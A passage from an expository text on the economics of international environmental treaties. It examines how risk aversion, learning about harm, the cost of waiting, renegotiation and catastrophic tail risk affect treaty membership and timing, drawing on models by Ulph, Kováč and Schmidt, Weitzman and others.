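### Why cautious states form smaller treaties

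Each state has the utility function from the earlier coin-toss example, u(π) = π^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ). When ρ is above 0, a state values an extra unit more when its payoff is low. The fixed sum π₀, which the earlier totals left out, now matters because it determines how badly off a state is when the harm is high. Ulph and colleagues set π₀ at 1.1 times the most harm that all the other states could do to one state. In the twenty-state example, where γ is equally likely to be 0.0615 or 0.1289, π₀ is 2.69.

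In a coalition of ten under No Learning, each member loses 1 − 10 × 0.0615 = 0.385 from restraint if γ is low and gains 10 × 0.1289 − 1 = 0.289 if γ is high. Restraint brings a loss on average, so ten risk-neutral members would not choose it, which is why the eleventh member was pivotal.

Risk-averse members give more weight to a gain or loss when they are worse off. If the ten restrain themselves, each ends up with 2.08 when γ is low, which is when they bear the loss, and 1.41 when γ is high, which is when they gain. At ρ = 0.99, a unit is worth about 1.47 times as much when γ is high as when it is low. The gain of 0.289 then counts as 0.426, which is more than the loss of 0.385, so the ten restrain themselves.

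The eleventh member can now leave without causing a collapse. By leaving, it gains 1 from its own activity and suffers only 0.0615 or 0.1289 in extra harm, depending on γ. It is better off outside in both cases, so no degree of risk aversion would keep it in. The stable coalition falls to ten, and each of those ten is pivotal because nine members would still carry on with the activity.

As ρ rises further, the same thing happens to the tenth member and then the ninth. Nine members restrain themselves fully once ρ is above about 2.2, and eight do so once it is above about 5.2. The coalition cannot shrink below eight, because seven members would carry on even if γ were high.

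In Ulph and colleagues' model, risk aversion makes the coalition smaller because the eleventh state can leave once the other ten are cautious enough to keep restraining themselves without it. Restraint is the safer choice. If no state restrained itself, each would end up with 2.46 or 1.12, a much wider gap than the 2.08 or 1.41 that ten members get by restraining themselves. Their explanation that risk-averse countries "shy away from the commitment" of membership is therefore misleading.

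### What can be proved, and what cannot

Under Full Learning, risk aversion has no effect on membership. States know γ when they decide whether to join, so they face no risk at that point. The coalition has seventeen members if γ is low and eight if it is high, whatever ρ is.

Under No Learning, Ulph and colleagues prove that a stable coalition always exists. Its size lies between the number that would join if γ were certain to be high and the number that would join if γ were certain to equal its average. Risk aversion therefore never enlarges the coalition and can shrink it. Outsiders do not restrain themselves at any ρ, because each unit of their own activity brings them more benefit than harm whether γ is high or low.

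Under Partial Learning, members choose their actions after learning γ, so risk aversion doesn't affect those choices. The eight-member coalition is always stable. Risk aversion changes only the probability of low harm required for the seventeen-member coalition to be stable too. In the example, this probability falls from about 0.95 when ρ is close to 0 to about 0.92 when ρ is 10. A state that leaves the larger coalition gains 0.87 if γ is high, and a risk-averse state values the last part of that gain less than the first.

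Risk aversion also makes partial restraint possible, because members may prefer to hedge. At ρ = 0.5, the ten members of the No Learning coalition each keep a little under half of their harmful activity. The treaty has only one fewer member than it would under risk neutrality, but it does much less good, with an expected total payoff of about −13 instead of −8.1.

The best arrangement still depends on the odds, the two values of γ and the exact shape of the utility function, so Ulph and colleagues turned to simulation.

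### Half a million simulated cases

They drew 500,000 random sets of values. Each had between 8 and 100 states, any probability of low harm, and a low and a high γ on either side of a random midpoint. For each set, they calculated which arrangement gave members and outsiders the highest total expected utility.

The second column of the table illustrates each ρ by showing the certain sum a state would accept in place of a coin toss between 50 and 150. The other columns show the percentage of cases in which each arrangement came first.

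| ρ | Certain sum accepted | No Learning best | Partial Learning best | Full Learning best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 86.8 | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 51.3 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| 0.99 | 87 | 36.3 | 2.1 | 61.6 |
| 2.5 | 71 | 16.6 | 2.3 | 81.1 |
| 5 | 59 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 89.5 |
| 10 | 54 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 92.1 |
| 20 | 52 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 91.7 |

Full Learning overtakes No Learning between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99, which is not an extreme level of risk aversion. Ulph and colleagues cite a survey by Meyer and Meyer (2006) that found empirical estimates of ρ from 0 to 100, depending partly on whether researchers measure it against wealth, income or profits. Ulph and colleagues consider 0 to 20 a reasonable range for countries.

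The simulations also fit the explanation based on pivotal members. When ρ is 0.05, the No Learning coalition is smaller than under risk neutrality in about 21% of cases. When ρ is 20, it is smaller in 90% of cases, and in nearly all of those it is as small as it would be if high harm were certain. Partial restraint is most common at intermediate values of ρ, occurring in about half of all cases when ρ is 0.99 or 2.5.

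The percentages depend on the ranges the values were drawn from. They do not estimate the chance that a real treaty would do better if states signed it later. They also measure how often an arrangement ranks first, not by how much.

### How robust is the reversal?

Ulph and colleagues first raised π₀, which makes states better off in every case and so less sensitive to the harm. The results changed a little more slowly as ρ rose, but Full Learning still came first in 11% of cases at ρ = 0 and 92% at the highest ρ. It was again ahead of No Learning from ρ = 0.99 upward.

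They then changed the utility function. In the original, a state's attitude to a gamble depends on the gamble's size relative to the state's payoff. In the alternative, u(π) = 1 − e^(−λπ), its attitude to a gamble of a given size doesn't depend on how well off it is. With λ set to match the earlier values of ρ, the share of cases in which No Learning ranked first fell from 83% to 2%, while Full Learning's share rose from 15% to 94%.

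Results for extreme values are less uniform. Full Learning ranks first at every tested value of ρ when high harm is almost certain, but it is never ahead when low harm is almost certain. If the high value of γ is close to 1, Partial Learning is best at any level of risk aversion, because a state that left the agreement would suffer nearly as much from its own activity as it gained.

Individual examples can also go against the trend. In the twenty-state example, Full Learning is best at ρ = 0.5, No Learning is best again at 0.99 and 2.5, and by ρ = 5 Full Learning is best and remains so. The switch between 0.5 and 0.99 occurs because ten members hedge at the lower value but restrain themselves fully at the higher one. Ulph and colleagues also tried six variations on the example at ρ = 2.5, changing the odds, the level of harm or the spread between the two harm values. No Learning remained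 best in only one, which had a narrower spread.

These checks all still assume that states are identical, that payoffs are linear, and that learning reveals the exact truth. In the risk-neutral models, differences between states and gradual choices can change the ranking by themselves.

### What if eleven states stayed in?

We can separate the effect of risk aversion from the effect of membership by supposing that the eleven risk-neutral members of the No Learning coalition became risk averse but could not leave. For each arrangement, the table shows the certain payoff that a state would value equally if it did not yet know γ or whether it would be a member. Only figures in the same row can be compared.

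| ρ | Members under No Learning | No Learning | Full Learning | No Learning if eleven stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2.29 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 10, partly restrained | 1.99 | 2.15 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 2.16 | 2.10 | 2.21 |
| 2.5 | 9 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 8, almost fully restrained | 1.61 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.370 | 1.371 | 1.759 |

If the eleven could not leave, No Learning would be better than Full Learning in every row, and its lead would grow from 4% at ρ = 0 to 28% at ρ = 10. A treaty of eleven insures against high harm, because eleven states would then restrain themselves instead of the eight that would join after learning the truth. The more risk-averse states are, the more they value the three extra members.

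In this example, risk aversion makes states care more about the bad case, which favours signing early, but it also means fewer of them sign, which favours waiting. At ρ = 2.5 the first effect is still stronger. Nine members produce an average total of −9.9, slightly worse than the −9.8 under Full Learning, but states prefer having nine members because nine do more good than eight when the harm is high.

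The insurance disappears by the time ρ reaches 10. Eight states restrain themselves under No Learning, and eight also do so under Full Learning if γ is high, so the outcome in the serious case is the same. If γ is low, seventeen states join under Full Learning instead of eight, and the total improves from −2.8 to −0.7. Waiting therefore helps only if the danger turns out to be mild. Very risk-averse states care little about that case, so Full Learning ranks only slightly ahead of No Learning in the last row.

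States have a reason to wait here only because they decide separately whether to join. A single world government would stop all activity at either value of γ, so it would have no reason to wait at any level of risk aversion. The states' reason therefore differs from a lone investor's, which is to avoid committing money to a project that may fail.

### When action adds to the risk

The argument so far depends on restraint being the safe choice, but some joint efforts are themselves risky. Boucher and Bramoullé give the example of the experimental fusion reactor ITER, which several governments fund without knowing whether it will succeed or how much society will gain if it does.

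Boucher and Bramoullé studied treaties under No Learning in two versions of the same game. In one, states reduce a pollutant. In the other, they contribute to something useful, such as research. Let b be the benefit to each state from one unit of effort by any state, c the cost to the state that makes the effort, and q a state's effort. The payoff to a contributor is then

bQ − cq

where Q is the total effort of all states. The payoff to a polluter has the same form but includes an extra loss of (nb − c)q_max, where n is the number of states and q_max is the most that each can pollute. No state can do anything about this loss, so risk-neutral states ignore it and behave identically in both games. But the loss depends on b, which is uncertain, and it is largest when b is high. Efforts to cut pollution bring their greatest benefit in exactly that case, so they reduce the overall risk.

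In the research game there is no such background loss. States that contribute nothing and receive nothing face no risk, and each contribution is a bet that b will be high. Risk-averse members contribute less for any given number of members, so it takes more of them to make full effort worthwhile, and membership may rise. If b takes the two damage values from the twenty-state example and c equals 1, members would be sure to make a full effort only once there were seventeen of them, while eleven would be enough if they were risk neutral.

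Uncertainty can even raise welfare in the research game, because the larger membership may make up for the risk. In the pollution game, Boucher and Bramoullé find that reducing uncertainty before the talks may have an extra benefit, because more states then join. They did not compare different times of learning, but their result is consistent with that of Ulph and colleagues.

The relevant distinction is whether states' actions increase or reduce the variability of their payoffs, rather than whether they produce something good or reduce something bad. According to Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion*, Hong and Karp made this correction in *International environmental agreements with exogenous and endogenous risk* (2014). Flood defences, for example, produce something good, but they reduce risk because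 they bring the most benefit when floods are severe. They therefore belong with pollution cuts, not with fusion research.

It may be hard to tell whether a real policy would make a country's welfare more or less predictable. Ohl (2002) points out that greenhouse gas emissions were associated with more variable rainfall, including more droughts and flash floods, but also with smaller daily temperature swings. Cutting emissions also has uncertain costs, which differ between countries. If cutting emissions made a country's welfare less predictable, risk aversion would make that country less willing to cooperate, and a country that liked risk might be the better partner.

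### Can states be cautious enough to need no treaty?

Endres and Ohl (2003), in *International environmental cooperation with risk aversion*, studied only two states. They valued each outcome by its average payoff and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the payoff can vary. In the simplest version, an outcome's value is its average payoff minus α times the standard deviation, where α represents risk aversion.

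Some invented numbers show how this can change the game:

| What a state and its neighbour do | Average payoff to the state | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| It carries on, the neighbour restrains itself | 4 | 2 |
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 1 |
| Both carry on | 2 | 4 |
| It restrains itself, the neighbour carries on | 1 | 2 |

At α = 0 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by carrying on, whatever its neighbour does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Once α is above 0.5, a state whose neighbour carries on would rather restrain itself than let the risk grow. The game is then chicken, in which each state wants the other to give way but will give way if the other does not. Once α is above 1, a state also prefers restraint when its neighbour restrains itself, so neither gains by abandoning mutual restraint. Endres and Ohl found the same two thresholds and called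 the game above the upper one an assurance game.

Finus and colleagues used this way of measuring risk in an earlier version of the twenty-state model. Under No Learning, states behave as if γ were equal to its average plus α times its standard deviation, which in the example is 0.0952 + 0.0337α. As α rises, the stable coalition shrinks, as it does in the later paper, until α reaches about 27. The adjusted γ is then 1, and every state restrains itself even without a treaty. Under Partial Learning, all twenty join. Learning does harm again above this threshold because, under Full Learning, states know that γ is well below 1, so three of them still stay outside and do not restrain themselves if it is low, and twelve do so if it is high.

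This second reversal probably deserves little weight. An outsider that stops its activity gives up a benefit of 1 to avoid harm to itself of 0.0615 or 0.1289. Stopping leaves it worse off in both cases, and it stops only because this narrows the gap between its two possible payoffs. A state that maximised expected utility would never accept that trade. In the later paper by Ulph and colleagues, outsiders continue the activity however risk averse they are.

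The earlier version also favours Full Learning by subtracting a penalty for risk under No Learning but not under Full Learning, although in both cases the states start out not knowing which γ they will face. In Finus and colleagues' simulations, the average score for Full Learning stays at −2.09 whatever α is, while the score for No Learning falls from −1.98 at α = 0 to −3.13 at α = 0.5. The 2019 paper applies the same utility function to all three arrangements, so it is better evidence that the ranking really changes.

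Milder caution can also reduce the need for a treaty if states can adjust gradually. In *Can Uncertainty Alleviate the Commons Problem?* (Bramoullé and Treich, 2005 draft of a 2009 article), risk-averse states without a treaty always pollute less when the damage is uncertain than when it is sure to equal its average. In one example with two states, each emits 0.50 units under certainty and 0.45 under uncertainty. Each state's expected utility rises from 0.500 to 0.522 because the benefit of the other's lower emissions outweighs the harm from the risk.

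If the same two states cooperate fully, uncertainty lowers their expected utility slightly, from 0.617 to 0.615. The gain from cooperating therefore falls from 0.117 to 0.094. Bramoullé and Treich conclude that uncertainty may make an agreement less likely, since it partly solves the problem the agreement is meant to solve. Young expected uncertainty to help negotiators, but he meant states' uncertainty about who would win or lose.

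The benefit disappears if only one of the two states faces uncertain damage. That state cuts its emissions, the other responds by emitting more, and this continues until the cautious state emits nothing and the other emits as much as both did before. Total pollution is the same as under certainty, and the cautious state alone bears the loss from cutting emissions.

### What the model leaves out about waiting

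Ulph and colleagues conclude that if states are significantly risk averse, "it pays them to wait", and suggest that this may be why an effective climate agreement took so long. But their model, like the risk-neutral one, only compares three fixed times of learning, and doesn't let states choose when to join.

If the states could choose one of the three learning cases before play began, they would all choose the same one, because they are identical and none yet knows whether it will be a member or an outsider. A real government can choose only for itself, and it has to decide whether to wait when others may sign without it. If enough others sign, it can benefit from their restraint as an outsider, but if it is pivotal, its absence may stop the treaty from working. The model has no stage at which a state could weigh these possibilities.

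The model also assumes that nothing happens while the states wait. In the twenty-state example, the advantage of waiting is so small that losing about 1.6% of every state's payoff during the wait would cancel it at ρ = 5, and losing less than 0.1% would cancel it at ρ = 10.

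## What does waiting cost, and would states choose to delay?

In the models so far, states lose nothing by waiting for the facts, but real states that put off a treaty go on causing harm until they sign one. In the twenty-state example, this harm outweighs most of what states could gain by learning the facts first, and they can get the same gain by signing early and renegotiating later.

### What cannot be undone

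A single decision-maker can have a good reason to wait. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that if an action cannot be undone and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value, known as option value.

Suppose one world government controls all twenty states, and γ is either 0.03 or 0.13, as in the earlier example. A period of full activity is worth 8 to the world if γ is low and −32 if it is high, while a period of restraint is worth 0. There are two periods, and the government learns γ between them. If γ has a 75% chance of being low, activity is worth −2 on average, so the government would normally stop. But if it has to scrap factories it can never replace, stopping now gives 0 in both periods. If it instead carries on for one period and then stops only if γ is high, it expects to lose 2 in the first period and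 gain 6 in the second, so it should wait.

Now suppose that restraint can be reversed but activity cannot, so that activity in the first period commits the world to activity in the second. If low harm has a probability of 85%, activity is worth 2 on average in each period, or 4 in total. If the government instead stops in the first period and resumes only if it learns that harm is low, it expects 6.8. It should therefore restrain itself before it knows the facts, even though activity looks better on average.

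Both acting and waiting are hard to reverse in climate policy, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time. Kolstad in 1996, and Alistair and David Ulph in 1997, studied how a government should act while it expects to learn more. The two problems are not quite symmetrical, because past emissions limit a government's options only if bad news would make it want to remove more pollution than it can. Otherwise it can compensate by cutting more later.

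Option value is a less reliable guide when several governments are involved. Masoudi, Santugini and Zaccour (2015), in *A Dynamic Game of Emissions Pollution with Uncertainty and Learning*, cite work by Ulph and Maddison in which emissions are irreversible and better information can make two countries worse off if they have no agreement.

### The price of a period without a treaty

Ulph and colleagues do not calculate how much states lose by waiting, but their formulas can be used to do so. The calculation here uses the twenty states with ρ = 5 and γ equally likely to be 0.0615 or 0.1289. It assumes that the states face the same problem in every period and will learn γ after the first, whether or not they have signed a treaty.

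If the states sign at once and never change the treaty, eight members restrain themselves almost fully, and the expected utility of all twenty states together is −0.750 per period. (Utilities are always negative at this level of risk aversion, so only the differences matter.) If the states wait, none of them restrain themselves in the first period, and the total is −1.680. From the second period onward, they have the treaty that suits the true γ, and the total is −0.704 per period.

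Waiting therefore costs 0.930 once and gains 0.046 in every later period. The cost is about twenty times the gain, so the states need more than twenty periods to recover it even if they care about the future as much as the present. If they value each period at δ times the one before, waiting pays only if

0.046 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.930

which requires a discount factor δ above about 0.95. If states discount the future at 3% a year, they should wait only if the facts will arrive within about 19 months.

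The same calculation gives very different results at other levels of risk aversion:

| ρ | Cost of one period without a treaty, compared with the later gain per period | Discount factor needed | Longest worthwhile wait at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 0.64 | 15 years |
| 0.99 or 2.5 | No later gain | Waiting never pays | None |
| 5 | 20 times | 0.95 | 19 months |
| 10 | 330 times | 0.997 | 5 weeks |

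The 15 years in the first row come from the hedging described earlier, which weakens the early treaty so much that the states lose little by going without it.

Very cautious states (ρ = 10), by contrast, have almost no reason to wait. As before, learning first helps them only if the harm turns out to be low, and while they wait they have no treaty even though the harm may be high. Ulph and colleagues' conclusion that significantly risk-averse states benefit from waiting depends on the assumption that they lose nothing by waiting.

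The calculation may overstate the cost because it assumes that states without a treaty continue at full activity. Masoudi and colleagues studied states that can adjust their emissions gradually and don't know how fast nature removes pollution. Without a treaty, these states emit less in total if they expect to learn about the removal rate than if they act as though their present beliefs will never change.

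This is because pollution carries over from one period to the next. If nature removes it more slowly than expected, the extra harm builds up for a long time and outweighs the harm avoided if nature removes it faster by the same amount. States that expect to learn take this into account, but a single state may still emit more because, in this model, it earns more from its own production when the others produce less. One country's emissions while states wait are therefore poor evidence of how seriously the group takes the danger.

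The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the wait itself ends in disaster.

### Who gains from waiting, and who pays

The totals don't show that states' interests conflict. Suppose each state already knows its role. At ρ = 5, eight states sign the early treaty and would also be members after learning γ. Nine stay out of the early treaty but would join after learning that the harm is low. The other three always stay out. The table gives the certain payoff per period that each state would value as much as its prospects.

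| State | No treaty | Early treaty | Treaty after learning | Discount factor above which waiting beats a permanent early treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a member (8 states) | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Joins only if harm is low (9 states) | 1.31 | 2.32 | 2.29 | Never |
| Never a member (3 states) | 1.31 | 2.32 | 2.47 | 0.97 |

Outsiders bear about 97% of the loss from waiting, because they benefit from the members' restraint. The eight members are barely better off with the early treaty than with none, so they lose little by waiting and gain more later. Unless they discount the future very heavily, they would rather wait than sign a treaty they can never change. Any one of them can also force the delay, because the treaty needs all eight signatures. Members and outsiders together can therefore lose a great deal from a delay that all eight members prefer.

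A late signature is weak evidence that a government was waiting for the facts. The nine states in the middle row would look cautious to an observer because they stay out while the science is uncertain and sign after it is settled. But they stay out at first because eight others are already carrying out the agreement, and they join only when the news is good.

### Signing now and deciding again later

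So far the states have had to choose between a permanent treaty now and a treaty after learning. If they can sign now and decide again once they know γ, waiting has no advantage. The total is −0.750 in the first period and −0.704 afterwards, which is better than waiting by 0.930 at any discount factor. Even the eight members prefer this, because they get the small benefit of the early treaty and still gain everything they would have gained by waiting.

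At ρ = 5, the freedom to renegotiate does no damage. If the harm proves high, the same eight states stay in and give up the little activity they had kept, and if it proves low, nine more join. Renegotiation does damage when states are risk-neutral, because three of the early treaty's eleven members would leave if the harm proved high. These states would do best to bind themselves permanently, but they would still rather sign and renegotiate than wait, since both lead to the same treaty after the first period and waiting leaves them without one until then.

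This depends on states being willing to join the early treaty when they know they will decide again later. In the example they are willing, because nothing they do in the first period affects the second. But real pollution accumulates. Ulph (2004) studied this case in *Stable International Environmental Agreements with a Stock Pollutant, Uncertainty and Learning*, using two periods and risk-neutral states. He compared fixed membership with variable membership, which lets states decide again in the second period.

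With fixed membership, the prospect of learning does not lower membership or world welfare unless expected harm and uncertainty are both high. With variable membership, learning raises membership in the second period but lowers world welfare. The result for fixed membership is more favorable to learning than that of the one-period model, in which Partial Learning usually came last. However, the most worrying dangers fall under the exception because they are probably severe and poorly understood.

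For most of the values Ulph tried, variable membership gave higher world welfare than fixed membership. A 2002 version, *International environmental agreements with a stock pollutant, uncertainty and learning*, found that fixed membership did better in only 20% of cases without learning and 2% with it. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, but they suggest that states which expect to learn should usually keep the right to decide again whether to be members.

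In Ulph's model, states also had no reason to hold back in the first period. The damage from each unit of pollution didn't depend on how much had already accumulated, so future learning could not affect how many states joined at the start. In *International environmental agreements, uncertainty and learning*, Ulph let the damage per unit change with the accumulated stock, but future learning still had almost no effect on current membership. The expectation of better evidence is therefore a poor explanation for a small treaty today if states can decide again later.

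### When the problem grows during the wait

Accumulating pollution can also change which treaties are possible. In the membership formula, a higher damage cost means fewer members. *An Infinite-Horizon Model of Dynamic Membership of International Environmental Agreements* (Ulph and Rubio, 2003) applies this to a stock of pollution that raises the damage cost as it grows, with states deciding in each period whether to belong. If the stock starts below its long-run level, membership falls as pollution builds up; if it starts above, membership rises as the stock declines.

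*The Size of Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Wagener and de Zeeuw, 2011) found a similar pattern with states that can vary how much they abate. In its model, five countries or blocs each need a new technology to cut their emissions. Members share the cost of developing it, while outsiders have to develop it alone. Without this cost sharing, only two would ever join.

In the main example, an agreement among all five states is stable while the stock of pollution is below about 390 units. Between 390 and 605 units, the largest stable agreement has four members, and above 605 it has three. The agreement shrinks because members abate more as the stock rises, so a member saves more by leaving, while the saving from sharing research stays the same.

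If nobody cut emissions, the pollution stock would grow by 25 units per unit of time. Starting from zero pollution, a full agreement would no longer be possible after about 16 units of time, and a four-member one after about 24. The time units are years if the discount rate of 0.03 is annual. A late agreement would have fewer members and face more pollution, which would settle at a higher level than under an early agreement.

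But cooperation can also grow over time. With a more expensive and more effective technology and a high initial stock, only three blocs can sustain an agreement at first. Their early efforts reduce the stock, which allows a fourth bloc and then a fifth to join. With a cheap and ineffective technology, an agreement can start with all five blocs and shrink to two as the stock rises.

Wagener and de Zeeuw acknowledge that the blocs in this model don't foresee changes in membership. If three blocs knew that two others would join later, or that some would leave, they might behave differently. The example also has no uncertainty. With uncertainty, the blocs would have to weigh the gain from acting early against whatever they could learn by waiting.

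### Preparing for talks that come late

States that expect to negotiate later may also use the time to improve their bargaining position. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) studies two regions that choose their own policies in a first period and negotiate over pollution in a second. In the talks, each region gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus a share of the joint gain.

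A simple version of their model uses two identical regions that start with only dirty equipment. Each unit of pollution in the second period costs each region 0.1, or 0.2 between them. Converting a share x of a region's equipment in one period costs x²/2, so the last part converted costs x per unit. The results are:

| When the regions agree | Converted in first period | Converted in second period | Still dirty |
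|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| In the second period | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Never | 10% | 10% | 80% |

If a region only wanted to meet the coming agreement at the lowest cost, it would convert 20% in the first period too. It converts only 10% because clean equipment would weaken its bargaining position in two ways. With equal bargaining power, each effect accounts for five percentage points of the difference.

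A region may have two reasons to invest less in clean equipment before talks. One is what Beccherle and Tirole call brinkmanship. A region with dirty equipment would pollute more if the talks failed, so the other region has more to lose and will concede more. The other reason is intertemporal substitution, which matters most for a region with little bargaining power. Its payoff depends mainly on how well off it would be without an agreement, and without one it would clean up less and so get less use from its earlier investment.

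A third effect appears if each additional unit of pollution does more harm than the last. A region that commits to high emissions then makes the other region's emissions more damaging, which pushes the other region to cut back.

In this version a late agreement is still better than none. But Beccherle and Tirole also found cases in which brinkmanship is so strong that pollution ends up higher than if the regions had never negotiated. They were particularly concerned about permits issued today that firms can use years later, because a region can issue too many of them before the talks. They recommend that countries that can't yet agree on an ambitious treaty at least agree to limit such permits.

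Their regions do not choose to delay. The model assumes that the first talks fail, and Beccherle and Tirole suggest four possible reasons, none of which is doubt about the size of the harm:

- Nobody can yet measure emissions reliably or agree on how to enforce limits.
- One government opposes a treaty, and the other waits for its successor.
- Each region has private information about its own costs.
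- An early agreement exists but has loopholes.

The second reason for delay involves a choice. Suppose one government values a treaty at 10 per period, and the other, which will soon leave office, values it at −15. The first government would have to pay the other at least 15 to cooperate early, but it values that period of cooperation at only 10, so it is better off waiting for the election.

### Vetoing an early agreement

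A country may also block an early agreement because a later one would require less of it. In *The Timing of Climate Agreements under Multiple Externalities*, Schmidt and Strausz (2011) studied two countries that benefit from one another's emission cuts and research. The countries can agree on emissions but not on research, and neither can pay the other. An early agreement sets emission targets before they do their research, and a late one after.

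Early targets have an advantage for the two countries together, because a country that has promised deep cuts has more reason to look for cheaper ways of making them. But the benefits may be badly divided. Suppose that both countries gain equally from one another's cuts, but only the first makes discoveries that the other can use. With simple quadratic costs, and each of these benefits worth 1 per unit, their gains compared with no agreement are:

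| | Country whose research helps both | Other country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early agreement | −0.08 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Late agreement | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Under the early agreement, the first country would have to cut 2 units, partly so that it does more research, which benefits the other country. Under the late agreement, it would have to cut only 1.5, because the research would already be done. The first country therefore vetoes the early agreement and waits for the late one, even though waiting loses the two countries together more than half of the possible gain. If the second country paid the first 0.4, both would do better under the early agreement.

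In Schmidt and Strausz's model, even a small difference between the countries can sometimes prevent an early agreement. Countries that differ greatly may still both prefer early targets if each has something the other wants, for example if one country's emission cuts help the other and the other's research helps the first. Both countries are certain about the harm, so better science would not remove the disagreement.

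### Waiting as a threat

Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, showed that being able to wait can also help states cooperate. In their model, states know the harm exactly and can negotiate again in every period until some of them sign a permanent treaty. If one expected member stays away, the others can put off signing for a period and wait for it to return, instead of settling for a smaller treaty.

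In the simplest version, restraint costs a state c and gives every state a benefit b. If all states expect k particular states to sign, the treaty holds when

c/b ≤ k < c/b + 1/(1 − δ)

Setting c = 1 and b = 0.0952 gives the earlier twenty-state example with a known γ. If the states care only about the present (δ = 0), the treaty has eleven members, as before. If δ is 0.9, a treaty of any size from eleven to twenty can hold.

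Suppose that all twenty states are expected to sign and one refuses. If the other nineteen signed anyway, each would gain 0.809 in every period. If they waited one period for the twentieth, each would gain nothing in the first period and 0.904 in every later one. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, signing is worth 8.09 in total and waiting is worth 8.14, so the nineteen wait. The state that refused gains nothing by this and loses a period of cooperation, so it does better to sign at the start, and no delay occurs.

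This solution depends on what the states expect. If they expect only eleven members, the treaty will have eleven, and the model cannot be used to predict which expectation they will hold. The threat also works only because the treaty is permanent, so states lose more by accepting a small one. If the nineteen could sign now and admit the twentieth on the same terms later, they would have no reason to wait, and the twentieth would have less to fear from refusing. Being free to renegotiate helps states adapt to new evidence, but it may weaken this threat.

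In another version, chance decides in each period which states are supposed to join. Signing then means giving up the chance to be an outsider in the next period, so states demand more from a treaty before joining. In the twenty-state example with δ = 0.9, a group of eleven would refuse to sign, because by waiting each state would have a 45% chance of being outside an eleven-member treaty in the next period. Only a treaty with nineteen or twenty members would hold.

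This also works when the number of rounds is limited. In an example with ten states and δ = 0.6, Kováč and Schmidt found that three would sign in the last possible round. Because states can expect that treaty if they wait, they would accept only a treaty of four in the round before, five in the round before that, and six in any earlier round. If the talks can run for enough rounds, six states sign at the start.

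Kováč and Schmidt compare their results with a 2016 model by Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad, in which states also choose how long a treaty lasts. States are reluctant to invest in clean technology if they will soon have to negotiate again, because the others can then ask more of them. In this model, only a large group commits for long enough to avoid the problem. If a state stays out, the remaining members sign a short agreement and wait for it to join, so its absence also delays investment. In a third model, by Larry Karp and Hiroaki Sakamoto, a series of one-period agreements can come before a lasting one, so states can cooperate to some extent while they wait for better terms.

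Delay can still happen in Kováč and Schmidt's model if states' choices depend on which round it is. Suppose every state expects a large treaty in the fifth round and expects nobody to join before then. A state that joined in the first round could not make a treaty worthwhile on its own, so it would gain nothing by joining early. All the states then lose four rounds of cooperation. More evidence about the harm would not help, because they already know how large the harm is.

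## What changes when the harm would be a catastrophe?

Ulph and colleagues consider their model particularly relevant to a small probability of catastrophic climate change. But their advice that risk-averse states should wait rests on cases where high harm is often quite likely, where harm grows in proportion to what states do, and where it never occurs while they wait. A catastrophe may be improbable, may come all at once when states pass a tipping point, and may happen before anyone has learned how large the danger is.

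Expected damage in Ulph and colleagues' simple examples is large, at about 7 to 68 percent of one state's own output. They report it as 0.34 to 3.40 percent of GDP, but those figures seem to be twenty times too low, because dividing the harm to one state by the combined output of all twenty reproduces them. In the main twenty-state example, if there is no treaty and γ proves high, each state loses 2.58 of the 3.69 it would otherwise have.

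In that example, high harm has a 50% chance, but in the case that worried them it is very unlikely. In the runs closest to that case, where low harm is almost certain, Full Learning never ranked first, even though states lose nothing by waiting.

### Small chances of very large losses

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes can dominate a decision, however unlikely they are. He set out this argument for climate policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the outcomes get worse.

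For example, with ρ = 2 the earlier utility formula becomes u(π) = −1/π, so halving a state's payoff makes its utility twice as negative. Suppose a state with a payoff of 1 has a 1% chance of falling to 1/2, a 0.5% chance of falling to 1/4, a 0.25% chance of falling to 1/8, and so on without end. The utilities are −2, −4, −8 and so on, so each possibility contributes −0.02 to expected utility, and the total has no lower limit. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the contributions would be −0.02, −0.004, −0.0008 and so on, for a total of −0.025.

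In the first case the distribution has a fat tail. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" holds that with a tail this fat, the expected gain from reducing the risk is infinite. He also concluded that fat tails can easily matter more in climate policy than the rate at which governments discount the future.

Weitzman expects fat tails because scientists have to estimate how widely outcomes can vary and have little evidence about extreme ones. He showed that this uncertainty fattens the tail even after they update their estimates on new data. If he is right, waiting decades for research could settle what is likely to happen and still leave the worst cases uncertain, a possibility that Full Learning rules out.

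The Yale economist William Nordhaus gave the main reply in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. One condition is that utility can fall without limit. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, cites Kenneth Arrow's objection that a person with such preferences would put an infinite value on staying alive, but nobody behaves that way in everyday life. If there is a worst possible utility, the sum in the example above is finite.

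Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Falling back on the basic ideas seems reasonable. Barrett points out that the theorem, taken literally, would also make treaties pointless. If no cost were too high to reduce the threat a little, each country would put its economy on a "climate war" footing whether or not the others did. The weaker claim, that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves a lot of weight, does not have this consequence.

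### A tipping point that everyone can see

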